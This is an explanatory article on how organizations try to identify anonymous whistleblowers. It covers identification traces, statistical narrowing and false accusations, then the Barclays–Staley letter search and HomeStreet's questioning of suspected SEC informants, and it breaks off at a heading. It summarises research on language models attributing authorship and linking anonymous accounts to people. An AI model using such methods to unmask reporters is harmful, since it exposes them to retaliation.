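# Cases of organizations trying to unmask anonymous whistleblowers and leakers

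## How an anonymous author can be identified

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing by people who learned of it through their work. Some whistleblowers sign their reports, while others send an unsigned letter, call a hotline without giving a name or pass documents to a journalist. Some organizations then try to identify them. Unmasking means finding out, or trying to find out, who is behind an anonymous report or disclosure. A leak investigation is an organization's search for the person who passed internal information to outsiders without permission. The targets of such searches have included a person who wrote letters to Barclays, a British bank, and Reality Winner, who printed a secret US intelligence report.

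### Anonymous, confidential, protected, leaked

A report is anonymous if its recipient does not know who made it, and confidential if the recipient knows but promises not to reveal the name. A warehouse worker who slips an unsigned note about a locked fire exit under the safety officer's door has reported anonymously. If she instead gives her name and the officer promises not to share it, her report is confidential.

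Confidentiality depends on people keeping a promise, and it weakens as more of them learn of the report. The anti-corruption organization Transparency International adds in its short guide *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* (2017) that the content alone may identify the reporter. To remain anonymous, a reporter must keep identifying details from the recipient. Crimestoppers, a British charity that takes tips about crime, describes an anonymous informant as "unidentifiable, untraceable and unreachable" in *What is the difference between anonymity and confidentiality?* Its staff deliberately leave even the caller's gender, location and relationship to the suspect out of their records. Unlike a crime line, an employer usually has a list of nearly everyone who could have written an anonymous letter.

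Whether the law protects the author is a separate matter. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation (dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm to someone because they reported) based on its subject, its recipient and how the author made it. In Great Britain, according to the government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* (2026), a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure shows one of a list of wrongs, such as a crime or a danger to health, and that it serves the public interest. The worker must also take it to a proper recipient, such as their employer or the relevant regulator. An accountant who tells the tax authority that her firm forges invoices easily meets these conditions, whereas an engineer who sends a gadget website photographs of an unreleased phone has leaked without making a protected disclosure.

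If an engineer gives a newspaper a file that shows her company hid a defect in its brakes but also contains forty pages of plans for next year's model, she may well be a whistleblower about the brakes and a leaker about the plans. British law protects disclosures to the press only in narrow circumstances. She must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, seek no personal gain and act reasonably. She must also meet a further condition, such as having already told her employer or a regulator much the same thing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum protections for whistleblowers in its member states, lifts liability only for information that she had reasonable grounds to think necessary for revealing the breach.

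Both sets of rules depend partly on what the author believed, which is hard to judge before anyone knows who the author is. So a searcher often starts without knowing whether the law protects the author. If an employer identifies and punishes someone who reported anonymously, the EU directive gives that person the same protection as someone who signed their report, provided they meet the same conditions.

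### Narrowing the pool

Anonymity comes in degrees. Under a standard definition, used in *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024), a person is anonymous within a set of people if nobody can tell her apart from the rest. In a search, that set is the pool of candidates who could have written the report or passed on the document, given what the searcher knows so far. Each new fact removes some of them. The usual measure is k-anonymity, which means that nobody can reduce the pool to fewer than k people (Evert, 2025, *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text*).

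Suppose a newspaper publishes a memo from a company with 2,000 staff. The access log, which records who opened, copied or printed a file and when, lists 40 people for the memo. Door-card records show that 10 of those 40 were in the building on the day someone printed it, and one of those 10 used the printer.

| What the searcher knows about the author | People left | Bits left | Bits this fact supplied |
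|---|---|---|---|
| Works for the company | 2,000 | 11.0 | – |
| Opened the file | 40 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Was in the building that day | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Used the printer | 1 | 0 | 3.3 |

The number of bits left is the base-2 logarithm of the number of people left. One bit halves the pool, as does the answer to a yes-or-no question to which half the pool would answer yes. Eleven halvings reduce 2,000 people to about one. A fact that is true of a share *p* of the pool supplies −log₂ *p* bits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explains this formula in a primer on identifying information. Since 2% of the staff opened the file, that fact supplies 5.6 bits.

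An employer needs little information to identify an anonymous author among its staff. EFF estimates that picking one person out of the whole world takes about 33 bits of information. A birthday supplies 8.5 of those bits, which narrows the world to about 19 million people and a company of 2,000 to five or six.

Bits from different facts can't always be added together. As EFF points out, someone who already knows your birthday learns nothing from your star sign. Similarly, if only the legal department could open a memo and the searcher already has the 40 names from its access log, learning that the author works in legal removes nobody. The table avoids double-counting because each row counts only the people who remained after the row above.

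Narrowing the list to one person does not prove that person is the author. They may have printed the memo for a meeting, and somebody else may have taken it from the tray, photographed a colleague's screen or used a borrowed password. If the author was never among the 40, the same process of elimination can just as easily identify the wrong person.

### Kinds of trace

Searchers draw their facts from seven main kinds of trace.

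- Content that only a few people knew points to those few, whatever words the author chose.
- Access logs turn a staff list into a shortlist, if the organization has kept them and the author used her own account.
- Physical traces include fingerprints, handwriting and DNA on paper, and tracking dots, the tiny yellow dots that many colour laser printers add to each page to encode the printer's serial number and often the date and time.
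- Communications records tell a searcher who telephoned or emailed a journalist or a regulator, and a searcher with no right to them may resort to pretexting, which means obtaining someone's records by pretending to be that person or someone entitled to them.
- Marked copies are versions of a document that differ slightly from one recipient to the next, so that a leaked copy shows whose it was.
- Writing style, from favourite phrases to habitual spelling mistakes, allows comparison with texts whose authors the searcher knows.
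- Questioning ranges from a chat with a manager to a formal interview or a polygraph, the "lie detector" that measures heart rate and other bodily responses.

A report's content can identify its author, and careful authors overlook this more easily than any other trace. Staufer and colleagues give the example of an employee at a fictional paint company who reports that her boss poured a toxin down a sink "after our group meeting". The word "our" narrows the possible authors to the five people in the group, and "after" identifies her if she alone stayed behind when the meeting ended. The report names nobody except, in one version, the boss. Deleting the details would protect her, but at the extreme the report becomes "somebody poured a liquid into something somewhere", which nobody can investigate.

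Identifying an author by writing style used to require an expert and a lot of text. Language models have made it easier, but the results depend heavily on which writing samples the searcher has. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a method that picked the right author out of ten about 85% of the time on film reviews and blog posts, using a single writing sample per author. Models are much less accurate without samples. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), researchers gave three models only the text and a list of author labels. The best model was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates and 8.0% with fifteen, compared with 33% and 7% for blind guessing. An employer has years of employees' email to use as samples.

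Rewriting a text can partly protect its author's anonymity. Staufer and colleagues built a tool that removes risky details and has a language model paraphrase the rest. On reviews by 62 film reviewers, it cut the accuracy of authorship attribution software from 98.81% to 31.22%, which is still about twenty times better than chance.

Models can also match people by what they write about. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took LinkedIn profiles and tried to find the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links. Their system could decline to guess, and they tuned it so that 90% of its guesses were right. It found 68% of the people in a pool of 1,000 accounts and still found 55% in a pool of 89,000. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works on anonymous authors, because the people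 tested had publicly linked their two accounts and so perhaps took little care to hide. They had also written many comments, which gave the system more to match than a one-page letter would. A long, detailed disclosure exposes its author far more than a short one. In a separate test on film discussions, at the same precision, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

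### How a search accuses the innocent

Suppose a test, such as a comparison of writing style, always flags the true author and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. In a pool of 40 people that includes the author, it flags the author and about 2 of the 39 innocent people, so a flagged person is the author about one time in three. If the organization runs the same test on all 2,000 staff, it flags the author and about 100 innocent people, so a flagged person is the author only about one time in a hundred, because the test covers many more innocent people.

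Those figures hold only if the author is in the pool. If there is a 50% chance that she is among the 40, a flagged person is the author about one time in five. If she is not among them, everyone the test flags is innocent.

A second test can make up for the weakness of the first if their errors are independent. If the second test is as accurate as the first, someone in the pool of 40 who fails both is the author about nine times in ten. But two experts who study the same letter for the same turns of phrase are likely to suspect the same innocent colleague, so the second opinion adds very little.

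The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, contains the best-known calculation of this sort. In its example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the polygraph is more accurate than the research supports. If the test is set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. Raising the threshold for failure reduces that number to 39, but 8 of the spies then pass. The council concluded that if agencies use polygraph screening at all, they should treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for action against the employee.

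A leak investigation differs from screening because the examiner can ask about a particular event. For that kind of test, the council found that polygraphs perform well above chance but well below perfection. It also found evidence that truthful people whom others believe guilty may show the same bodily reactions as liars. This is a problem when testing the last few people on a shortlist, who are already under suspicion.

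### Why organizations search, and why reporters fear it

Organizations sometimes have good reasons to search for a leaker. A company whose designs appear in the press may lose money and needs to prevent further leaks. A security breach may put people in danger, and whoever took one document may have taken others. The European Union's directive on whistleblower protection leaves room for such inquiries, because a whistleblower remains criminally liable if obtaining the information was a crime in itself, such as breaking into a computer. However, the directive treats the disclosure of trade secrets as lawful if the whistleblower meets its conditions.

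Organizations also search for an author because the accusation may be malicious. An anonymous letter can ruin an innocent manager. Under the directive, the manager keeps the presumption of innocence and the right to a defence, and member states must provide penalties for people who knowingly report falsehoods. But a search usually begins before anyone has established whether the allegation is false. The British *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* reminds employers that an untrue allegation is not necessarily malicious. Checking the allegation first requires few resources and may remove the reason for the search.

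Finally, investigators often need to ask the author questions. Anonymous reports are harder to investigate, and Transparency International notes that opponents of anonymity often complain that such reports lack detail. This difficulty is real, but it justifies contacting the author rather than identifying them. A reporting channel (the hotline, form, mailbox or office through which an organization receives concerns) can let both sides exchange messages while the author stays anonymous.

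Reporters fear retaliation. Staufer and colleagues list rumours, subtle harassment, job loss, blacklisting and, in extreme cases, death threats. A European Union directive tells member states to prohibit retaliation, including poor references, withheld promotions and referrals to a psychiatrist. If a reporter shows in court that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had other, justified grounds. This rule is harder for an anonymous reporter to use because she must first show that the report was hers. Transparency International mentions the lack of any document connecting the worker to the disclosure as one reason some organizations offer anonymous reporters less support.

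No article of the directive specifically forbids trying to identify an anonymous author. Its duty of confidentiality forbids disclosing a whistleblower's identity, or any information that could reveal it, to anyone except the staff authorized to handle reports. Member states must also penalize anyone who hinders reporting. In Great Britain, employers have no general duty to provide confidentiality, though it is best practice.

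The two innocent people in the pool of 40 made no report. The directive also protects colleagues connected with the reporter who could suffer retaliation at work, but it is far from clear whether this covers someone the employer has mistaken for the reporter.

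## The Barclays chief executive and the anonymous letters, 2016–2018

In the summer of 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, twice told the bank's security department to find out who had written an anonymous letter about him and a banker he had helped recruit. The search failed, but two British regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430 for the attempt in May 2018, and Barclays paid $15 million in a settlement with New York's regulator that December.

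The British regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. They set out their findings in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2018). The two documents share most of their wording, so neither independently confirms the other. Staley settled early, so no tribunal tested the findings.

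### Two letters and a first search

On 21 June 2016 a member of the Barclays board received a letter from "John Q. Public", an American placeholder name for an ordinary citizen. The author claimed to represent a long-term institutional shareholder. The letter was about a senior banker Barclays had just hired, whom the regulators call Employee A. It raised personal matters about him, Staley's handling of them when both men worked at a previous employer, and how Barclays had recruited him. The author claimed to have sent copies to other board members, but not to Staley.

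The letter reached the bank's Group Compliance department on the same day. Compliance regarded it as a whistleblowing report, and its Investigations and Whistleblowing team later opened a case. Staley did not know this when he read the letter, on or before 23 June. On 23 June, at the request of two senior colleagues, he told the board that the personal issues were old, that he had not made the decision to hire Employee A and that he still thought him a good hire. He also emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank who had worked with both men, and three days later he discussed it with another. According to the FCA, he wanted them to support Employee A if the letter became public.

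A second letter, making similar complaints, arrived at the bank's New York office on 24 June. Its writers claimed to be Barclays employees. According to Hamblin (2019), in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*, they signed themselves "Concerned FIGers", after the Financial Institutions Group, the division that Employee A had joined. If the signature was accurate, it narrowed the possible writers from the whole bank to one division.

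By 28 June Staley knew of the second letter and suspected a campaign. He asked Group Security, which investigates threats to the bank, to get the first letter from human resources and identify its author. Human resources never handed over the letter, but Group Security told colleagues in the United States that they might have to examine a letter and envelope, and asked what their contacts there could do to trace a sender.

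The next day Staley met the heads of compliance, legal and human resources, along with his chief of staff. He was told that trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter was generally a bad idea, that Compliance might be treating the first letter as a whistleblowing report, and that he should therefore stay out of it. He was frustrated but accepted the advice. The whistleblowing team told Group Security that tracing the author was unacceptable, and Group Security told its American colleagues that it no longer needed their help.

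### The call of 8 July and the second search

On 5 July Staley received a monthly report that listed two linked whistleblowing cases about an anonymous letter. Two days later he had his office ask whether the letters counted as whistleblowing reports. The whistleblowing team said they did. Neither Staley nor his office could later recall whether anyone had told him the answer.

On 8 July Compliance updated Staley by telephone. According to the FCA, he was told that the investigation was not formally over, that the recruitment allegations appeared to be unsubstantiated, and that Compliance would not try to identify the author in this case. Staley did not remember the details of the call, but he had taken it to mean that the first letter no longer counted as a whistleblowing report and that he was free, as chief executive, to decide what to do about it. He did not check this or mention that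 he meant to start searching again. Compliance noted afterwards that it had updated him and that there was nothing to follow up.

On 11 July Staley told Group Security that he had clearance to look for the author. He did not tell anyone in Compliance, Legal or human resources, or any of his fellow directors. His office sent Group Security a copy of the envelope on 12 July, and Group Security had the original sent to a Barclays employee in the United States, who took it to outside contacts. On 27 July those contacts supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage purchase.

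These four details describe a single transaction without naming the customer. When Staley texted for news on 2 August, Group Security replied that it was trying to get video of the purchase. Seeing the buyer's face could have helped Staley identify the author, since he thought he already knew the likely candidates. On 3 August Group Security reported that it could not get the footage and had not identified the author. Staley asked whether the bank could at least reply to the author, and on 5 August he learned that it could not.

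By mid-September the whistleblowing team had found the allegations in both letters unsubstantiated. The search stayed hidden until early 2017. According to KYC360, a publisher for compliance professionals, a whistleblower reported Staley's conduct to the board that January. The board commissioned an investigation and in early March told the regulators, who opened their own investigations on 7 April. Staley apologised to the board.

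Nobody knows whether the letters were protected disclosures. British law protects workers, so it would not have covered a writer who really was a shareholder and did not work for the bank.

### Why Staley thought he could search, and why the regulators disagreed

When Staley first read the letter, he did not regard it as whistleblowing, for several reasons. It complained about a hire rather than misconduct, it concerned events at another company, and it purportedly came from a shareholder. He also thought it was false and malicious, and he suspected a former colleague from the previous employer. Recruiting senior people from competitors was central to his plans for the bank, and he worried that such attacks would make it harder. He also felt that Barclays owed its new employee some protection.

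The FCA accepted that the chief executive had correctly understood the bank's whistleblowing policy, which in 2016 covered only employees and other workers. But anyone can claim to be a shareholder in an unsigned letter, and an employee who fears retaliation has an obvious motive for doing so. The whistleblowing team handled reports from inside and outside the bank in the same way, partly because it could seldom tell them apart.

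The second letter made his position much weaker. Staley did not try to identify its author because the letter purported to come from employees and might therefore fall under the policy. But he also thought the same people had probably written both letters. If so, identifying the author of the first would also expose an author of the second, whom he had accepted he should not pursue. He avoided this conclusion only by assuming that all of them were outsiders. The regulators held that a careful chief executive would have seen that he could not treat the two letters separately.

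Staley was also the wrong person to decide, because he was a subject of the complaint and a key witness to it. He had instigated Employee A's hiring, though he took no part in the interviews, and he believed that some of the older allegations about Employee A were true. The regulators concluded that he should have kept his distance, doubted his own objectivity and left Compliance in control. They were also concerned about how a search might look to its target. Staley hoped to head off further allegations, and a complainant who learns that the chief executive is looking for them may well feel pressured to withdraw.

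Staley had known since 29 June that the letter might be a whistleblowing report. Before resuming the search, he should have told Compliance what he intended to do and got it to confirm expressly that the letter was not one and that he was allowed to look for the author. Instead, he relied on his own interpretation of a telephone call and made no formal record of it. In the FCA's view, he would have learned that the case was still open if he had asked directly.

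### The exception for false and malicious reports

Barclays' policy allowed the bank to identify an anonymous whistleblower only if the Investigations and Whistleblowing team found that the allegations were false and made maliciously. The bank could then take disciplinary action. In practice, Group Compliance decided whether there were grounds to identify the author and directed any search.

Staley believed from the start that the letter was false and malicious, but his belief did not count under the policy. The team never found the letter to be either. It called the allegations "unsubstantiated", which means that it had not found evidence for them, not that it had shown them to be false.

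Under its policy, the bank could try to identify the author only after establishing that the letters were false and malicious. The FCA found that Staley instead wanted to identify the author to prove that the letters were false and were not whistleblowing reports.

This order protects honest reporters, but it makes the exception difficult to use properly. Investigators can often test an allegation without knowing who made it, but the evidence for malice usually lies in who the author is and what they stood to gain. A bank that applies the condition strictly can therefore rarely meet it from an unsigned letter alone, unless the letter reveals the motive, for example by demanding money. If the bank instead infers malice from the harshness of the accusation, the exception covers almost any letter that offends a powerful person. Much therefore depends on who decides whether the exception applies.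 At Barclays, a department that the letter did not accuse made that decision, until Staley went around it.

### The British rules for banks

Staley's search took place when only some of the UK's whistleblowing rules for banks were in force. Until 6 September 2016 the FCA offered only guidance, which reminded firms of the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, the law that protects British whistleblowers, and encouraged them to adopt reporting procedures. The PRA, however, already required banks to give employees an independent internal channel for reporting breaches. Since 7 March 2016 each bank had also needed a whistleblowers' champion, a senior person responsible for overseeing its whistleblowing arrangements.

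The full rules took effect on 7 September, about a month after Group Security gave up. They cover any person with a concern about a firm's activities, including shareholders and customers. A "reportable concern" can be a breach of the firm's policies, behaviour likely to harm its reputation or finances, or anything that could be the subject of a protected disclosure. The FCA's version requires a firm to be able to handle anonymous reports and to take reasonable measures to prevent anyone under its control from victimising whistleblowers. The firm must also keep records, train its British staff, report to its board at least once a year, and tell the FCA promptly when it loses an employment tribunal case to a whistleblower.

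Under these rules the letter from "John Q. Public" would have counted as whistleblowing whether or not its author worked for the bank. Staley knew the change was coming. On 28 July, the day after he received details of the postage, he attended a meeting where the board approved new duties for the bank's audit committee, covering whistleblowing "by any person (including anonymous disclosures)". The FCA concluded that he should have been particularly sensitive to whistleblowing while the rules were changing.

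Even the new rules, as the FCA sets them out, contain no outright ban on trying to identify an anonymous reporter. The regulators instead punished Staley under Individual Conduct Rule 2, a general rule that requires people in regulated firms to act with "due skill, care and diligence". The test is what a reasonable chief executive would have done in the same circumstances, and regulators expect more of a chief executive than of other staff.

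The regulators found that Staley had not broken Rule 1, which requires integrity. The FCA announced that he had made "serious errors of judgement", and in its notice it classed the breach it did find as negligent. So the regulators accepted that he had honestly misunderstood the call of 8 July, and blamed him for failing to check.

### How the fine came to £642,430

Both regulators based their penalties on Staley's pay. He had been in the job for less than a year, so they scaled his earnings up to twelve months to get £4,589,048.62. The FCA then takes a percentage set by the seriousness of the breach, which can be 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. It put Staley's breach at the second level, 10%. The PRA, which has its own penalty policy, also chose 10%.

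| Step | FCA | PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Financial gain to take away | £0 | £0 |
| 10% of £4,589,048.62 | £458,904.86 | £458,900 |
| Adjustment for aggravating and mitigating factors | none | none |
| Increase for deterrence | none | none |
| After 30% off for early settlement | £321,233.40 | £321,230 |
| Fine | £321,200 | £321,230 |

The two fines totalled £642,430, or 14% of Staley's annual pay, and would have been £917,800 without the discount. He kept his job, but Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*. The fines and the bonus cut together came to about a quarter of his annual pay.

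### What New York added

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises Barclays' branch in New York City, where Staley had a second office. On 18 December 2018, DFS published a consent order, a settlement containing its findings. Barclays (2018) announced the $15 million penalty the same day and said that all regulatory investigations into the events were over. American Banker noted that DFS did not fine Staley himself. DFS found that the bank had operated in an unsafe and unsound manner because it lacked effective controls on whistleblowing. The law firm Orrick's summary, *NYDFS fines international bank $15 million after whistleblower investigation* (2018), lists a second violation, Barclays' failure to report the misconduct to DFS immediately after discovering it.

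The British notices identify the people who traced the postage only as "contacts in the US", but summaries of the New York order are more specific. *New York Issues Whistleblower Guidance to All DFS-Regulated Institutions* (Cooley and Robinson, 2019) describes a Barclays cybersecurity analyst on temporary assignment to an outside organization whose members included law enforcement agents. The analyst asked contacts in US agencies for help. According to Hamblin, the analyst then told an inspector at the investigative arm of the US Postal Service that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved "potential criminal activity". The inspector did not learn that the letter was about the hiring of an executive, or that Barclays had no evidence of a crime.

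This resembles pretexting, except that the analyst seems to have misdescribed the letter rather than pretended to be someone else. Barclays had no power to demand details of when and where the stamp was bought, but it obtained them from a public investigator by giving a misleading account of why it wanted them.

DFS also thought the board should have made sure in June 2016 that Staley had nothing more to do with the investigation. His chief of staff had attended the 29 June meeting and later heard from the whistleblowing team that the letters were formal cases, but did not object when Staley said he would search again. KYC360 reports that DFS quoted another influential figure at the bank, who had said of people unwilling to sign their complaints, "why should we listen to you?"

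The bank's whistleblowing arrangements were good on paper. Cooley and Robinson list the features that DFS credited, including anonymous reporting channels, a dedicated investigations team, annual training and a written policy on anonymity. DFS found a limited gap that mattered in this case: the procedures gave too little guidance on complaints that were about senior managers and might also reach them. The most senior managers and the directors were also exempt from the annual whistleblowing training, though they were the most likely to face such a complaint.

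### Where the accounts differ

The British and American accounts agree on the outline but part ways on several points, two of which affect how serious Staley's conduct looks.

| Point | British notices | New York's findings, as summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Which author Staley sought | The first letter's only | Both letters' |
| What he heard in the July call | Compliance would not try to identify the author | He must not try, and no exception applied |
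| When work on the trace began | Group Security had taken no specific steps by 29 June | The analyst had already asked law enforcement contacts for help |
| Who supplied the postage details | "Contacts in the US" | A US postal inspector |

According to the BBC, DFS found that Staley had directed the head of security to look for the writer of both letters, whereas the FCA and PRA found that he deliberately left the second letter alone. The known evidence fits the British version better, at least as a description of the work done, because the envelope, the postage and the missing video all relate to the first letter. Hamblin's summary of the New York order also describes the analyst tracing only the first. The difference would have mattered little to the author if the same person wrote both letters. It matters more to Staley's defence, because his claim to have respected the policy depends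 on his having left the supposed employees alone.

The disagreement over the July call is more important. According to Hamblin's summary, the head of the whistleblowing team urged Staley not to try to identify anyone, told him that the narrow exceptions to confidentiality did not apply, and believed that Staley had agreed. Staley resumed the search three days later. Nobody in Compliance had written down this advice, and nobody had recorded the earlier advice of 29 June. Compliance did note that it had updated Staley and had nothing to follow up, but the note does not establish what either side said. DFS rightly criticised the missing records, because they are needed to determine whether Staley misunderstood the advice or defied it.

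New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) also changed its public account of Staley's motives about three hours after publishing it online, according to Bloomberg's *Details of Staley Allegations Are Revealed, Then Deleted, by DFS*. In the first version, Staley wanted to protect the executive from "unwanted and unfair publicity". In the second, he probably wanted to protect him from a "personal attack", which is closer to Staley's own explanation. DFS, Barclays and Staley's former employer declined to comment on the change.

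### The duty to report future searches

The British regulators placed Barclays under a special reporting duty rather than fining it. Barclays agreed to the duty, which the FCA called the first of its kind. The PRA's *Imposition of New Requirements Pursuant to Section 55M(5)* (2018) required the bank to tell the regulators, for each year from 2018 to 2020, how many times it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. For every attempt, it had to explain how it had followed its own policy and hand over the whistleblowing team's records. It also had to report all whistleblowing cases against senior managers or directors, and every allegation of retaliation.

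Each report was due by 31 March of the following year, with the last due in 2021. Each came with a signed certificate, normally from the whistleblowers' champion, that the information was complete and that senior managers and directors had taken the bank's whistleblowing training, including how to recognise a whistleblower's report.

The duty left Barclays free to search under its exception for false and malicious reports. But someone outside the bank would examine each decision to use the exception, and an executive considering a search would know this in advance. The DFS settlement similarly required a report on whistleblowing complaints since January 2017, on attempts to identify whistleblowers and on retaliation, according to Orrick.

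The British duty's weakness was its reliance on the whistleblowing team's records. Staley told that team nothing in July 2016, so its records would not have shown his search, and an honest champion could have signed an inaccurate certificate. Changes inside the bank had to cover this risk. In 2017 Barclays commissioned the accounting firm Deloitte to review its whistleblowing procedures and the law firm Clifford Chance to review its security office, including that office's dealings with law enforcement. It then changed the oversight of the security office, and it also adopted procedures to keep complaints from reaching the people accused in them.

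The reports went to the regulators, and the requirement did not oblige anyone to publish them. Whistleblowing reports to the FCA fell from 1,340 in 2014/15 to 900 in the year to March 2017, according to a post on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. These figures are weak evidence of the case's effect because they cover reports about all firms and end a week before the regulators opened their investigations into Barclays.

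### Was the penalty too light?

There is a good case that the penalty was too light. Staley ran one of the world's largest banks, and he resumed the search for the letter writer after the bank's chief lawyer and its head of compliance had advised him against it. The regulators described anonymous reporting as critical to their work, but they chose the lowest rate above zero on the FCA's scale. If both had applied a 40% rate, the fine after the discount would have been about £2.57 million. Staley also remained chief executive, which an employee could reasonably consider when deciding whether to send an anonymous letter.

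The regulators justified their restraint on the grounds that Staley made no money from the breach, customers and investors lost little or nothing, and he had a clean record. The PRA placed his behaviour at the lower end of seriousness because it was a single, brief incident that ended when colleagues told him to stop.

The last of these reasons is hard to accept. Staley stopped on 29 June but started again twelve days later, and the second search ended for lack of video footage. Financial loss is also a poor measure here, because the main harm from unmasking is that other people keep quiet. The PRA took this risk into account when it set the rate, writing that the damage to the whistleblowing culture would have been high if Staley had identified who wrote the letters.

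Whether the penalty was fair depends on whether the finding of negligence was right. A fine of 14% of his pay, a public censure and a reduced bonus are a substantial punishment for failing to ask a question if Staley honestly misread the call of 8 July, but the penalty looks lenient if New York's version is right and he had just heard an explicit warning. By comparison, a later, unrelated case ended in a fine of £1,107,306.92 and a ban from senior financial roles, as reported in FX News Group's *FCA gives James Staley until August 6th to pay £1.1M fine*. In that case, the FCA found that he had recklessly approved a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A written note of the July call might have shown which version was true, but there was none, and Staley got the benefit of the doubt.

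## HomeStreet Bank's search after a regulator's inquiry, 2015–2017

In April 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded companies, asked HomeStreet, a financial company in Seattle, for documents about its accounting. HomeStreet's executives had no letter like the one Barclays received, but they assumed from the request that someone had informed on the company and began asking staff who it was. There is no sign that they found anyone. In January 2017 HomeStreet agreed to pay $500,000 to settle charges over the accounting and its treatment of possible whistleblowers.

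Most of what is known comes from the SEC's 2017 settlement order, *In the Matter of HomeStreet, Inc. and Darrell van Amen*. HomeStreet neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court ruled on them.

### The complaint inside the company

Between 2006 and 2008, HomeStreet made about 20 fixed-rate commercial loans. It paired each with an interest rate swap, a contract meant to gain value when the loan loses value and vice versa. Changes in a swap's value normally count towards profit every quarter, which makes profits erratic. Hedge accounting lets a company also count the opposite change in the loan, so that the two roughly cancel out. A company can use it only while the swap and the loan offset each other. HomeStreet tested this with a ratio of the two changes, which had to fall between 80% and 125%, so a swap that lost $100,000 while its loan gained $70,000 would fail.

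When a hedge failed, treasury staff changed another figure in the loan's valuation until the ratio passed, although HomeStreet's written procedures let them update only the interest rate. The SEC counted 64 such adjustments between 2011 and October 2014. Darrell van Amen, the treasurer, ordered some of them and oversaw the practice. He said he assumed the hedges could not be ineffective because the loans and swaps were linked economically.

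In October 2014 three treasury employees refused to make another adjustment. They went to human resources and to an executive whom the SEC calls Executive A. All four then told senior management that earlier accounts might be wrong too, and asked for an independent investigation. A board committee investigated with outside lawyers. HomeStreet concluded that the adjustments were incorrect, while the committee found no sign that van Amen had meant to deceive anyone. In its quarterly report on 13 November, HomeStreet disclosed errors in 14 of the hedges. It judged the errors too small to require corrected accounts but admitted a material weakness in its controls.

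The four had complained openly, and the company had acted within weeks. But their openness made them the obvious suspects when the SEC contacted the company five months later.

### The questions and the legal bills

HomeStreet said it conducted the search to understand the nature of the SEC's investigation. By then only one of the three treasury employees still worked there. A senior executive asked him whether he had taken the matter to the SEC and, when he said no, whether he knew who had. When he resigned, a second executive said in the exit interview that he thought he could name the person who had "done this" to HomeStreet. The same executive then called in Executive A, who had given notice in March, and asked whether he was the whistleblower or knew who was. Executive A answered no to both.

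HomeStreet could learn very little from these answers, because an informant who fears retaliation will deny it just as an innocent colleague will. If there was a 25% chance that Executive A was the informant, and nine in ten informants would deny it, his denial would lower the chance only to about 23%. The question still forces an informant to expose himself, lie to his employer, or look guilty by refusing to answer.

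After Executive A left HomeStreet in June, the SEC asked him for information and he hired a lawyer. An indemnification agreement, in which a company promises to cover an executive's legal costs, required HomeStreet to pay the lawyer's invoices within 20 days of receiving them. When the lawyer asked for payment for work done in July and August, HomeStreet's lawyer questioned whether the agreement covered Executive A if he had been a whistleblower. In an email on 23 October, HomeStreet's lawyer offered to drop the point if Executive A stood by his denial and his lawyer confirmed knowing of no facts that contradicted it.

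Executive A's lawyer refused on 27 October. He replied that withholding payment from someone for talking to the SEC would almost certainly break the SEC's rules, and that his client had already told two senior managers he was not the source. HomeStreet's lawyer asked twice more that day, the second time trying to treat a remark in the refusal as a new denial that Executive A was the source. Executive A's lawyer did not respond, and HomeStreet paid in full the next day.

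HomeStreet also paid legal costs for several other witnesses but asked none of them whether they had gone to the SEC. It appears to have singled out Executive A as a suspect, though the SEC did not say whether the others had the same kind of agreement. HomeStreet may have had a valid contractual reason to ask. Its lawyer wanted confirmation that Executive A "did not initiate or trigger" the investigation, which suggests that the agreement excluded proceedings he had started. But a company can apply such a clause to a regulator's investigation only by finding out who went to the regulator, so relying on it amounts to searching for the whistleblower.

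### Was there an informant at all?

The SEC found in its order that HomeStreet presumed there was a whistleblower, but it did not say whether anyone had reported the accounting before April 2015. That omission is weak evidence of whether HomeStreet was right, because the SEC's whistleblower programme offers informants confidentiality.

A simpler explanation is that someone at the SEC read HomeStreet's quarterly report, which had disclosed the errors and weak controls five months earlier. The accounts differ on how sure HomeStreet was that a complaint had prompted the request. According to the order, the company assumed that the request "could have been" a response to a complaint. According to the SEC's press release, *Financial Company Charged With Improper Accounting and Impeding Whistleblowers* (2017), it presumed that the request was one. Radical Compliance's *A Whistleblower Sanction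 Worth Your Attention* (2017), a commentary for compliance officers, describes the executives as believing that only a whistleblower could have prompted the SEC to look.

This kind of search is especially dangerous for innocent people when there may be no informant. Suppose HomeStreet had put the chance that there was an informant at 50%, and the chance that the informant, if there was one, was among the four internal complainants at 80%. Those estimates would imply a 60% chance that none of the four had informed the SEC, and an average chance of only 10% for each of them.

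HomeStreet could have tested its guess without questioning anybody, by comparing the SEC's request with the quarterly report. A close match would have suggested that the report prompted the request, but if the SEC had asked for a particular memo that the report never mentioned, an insider would have been more likely. Even strong evidence of an insider would not have justified trying to identify that person.

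### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

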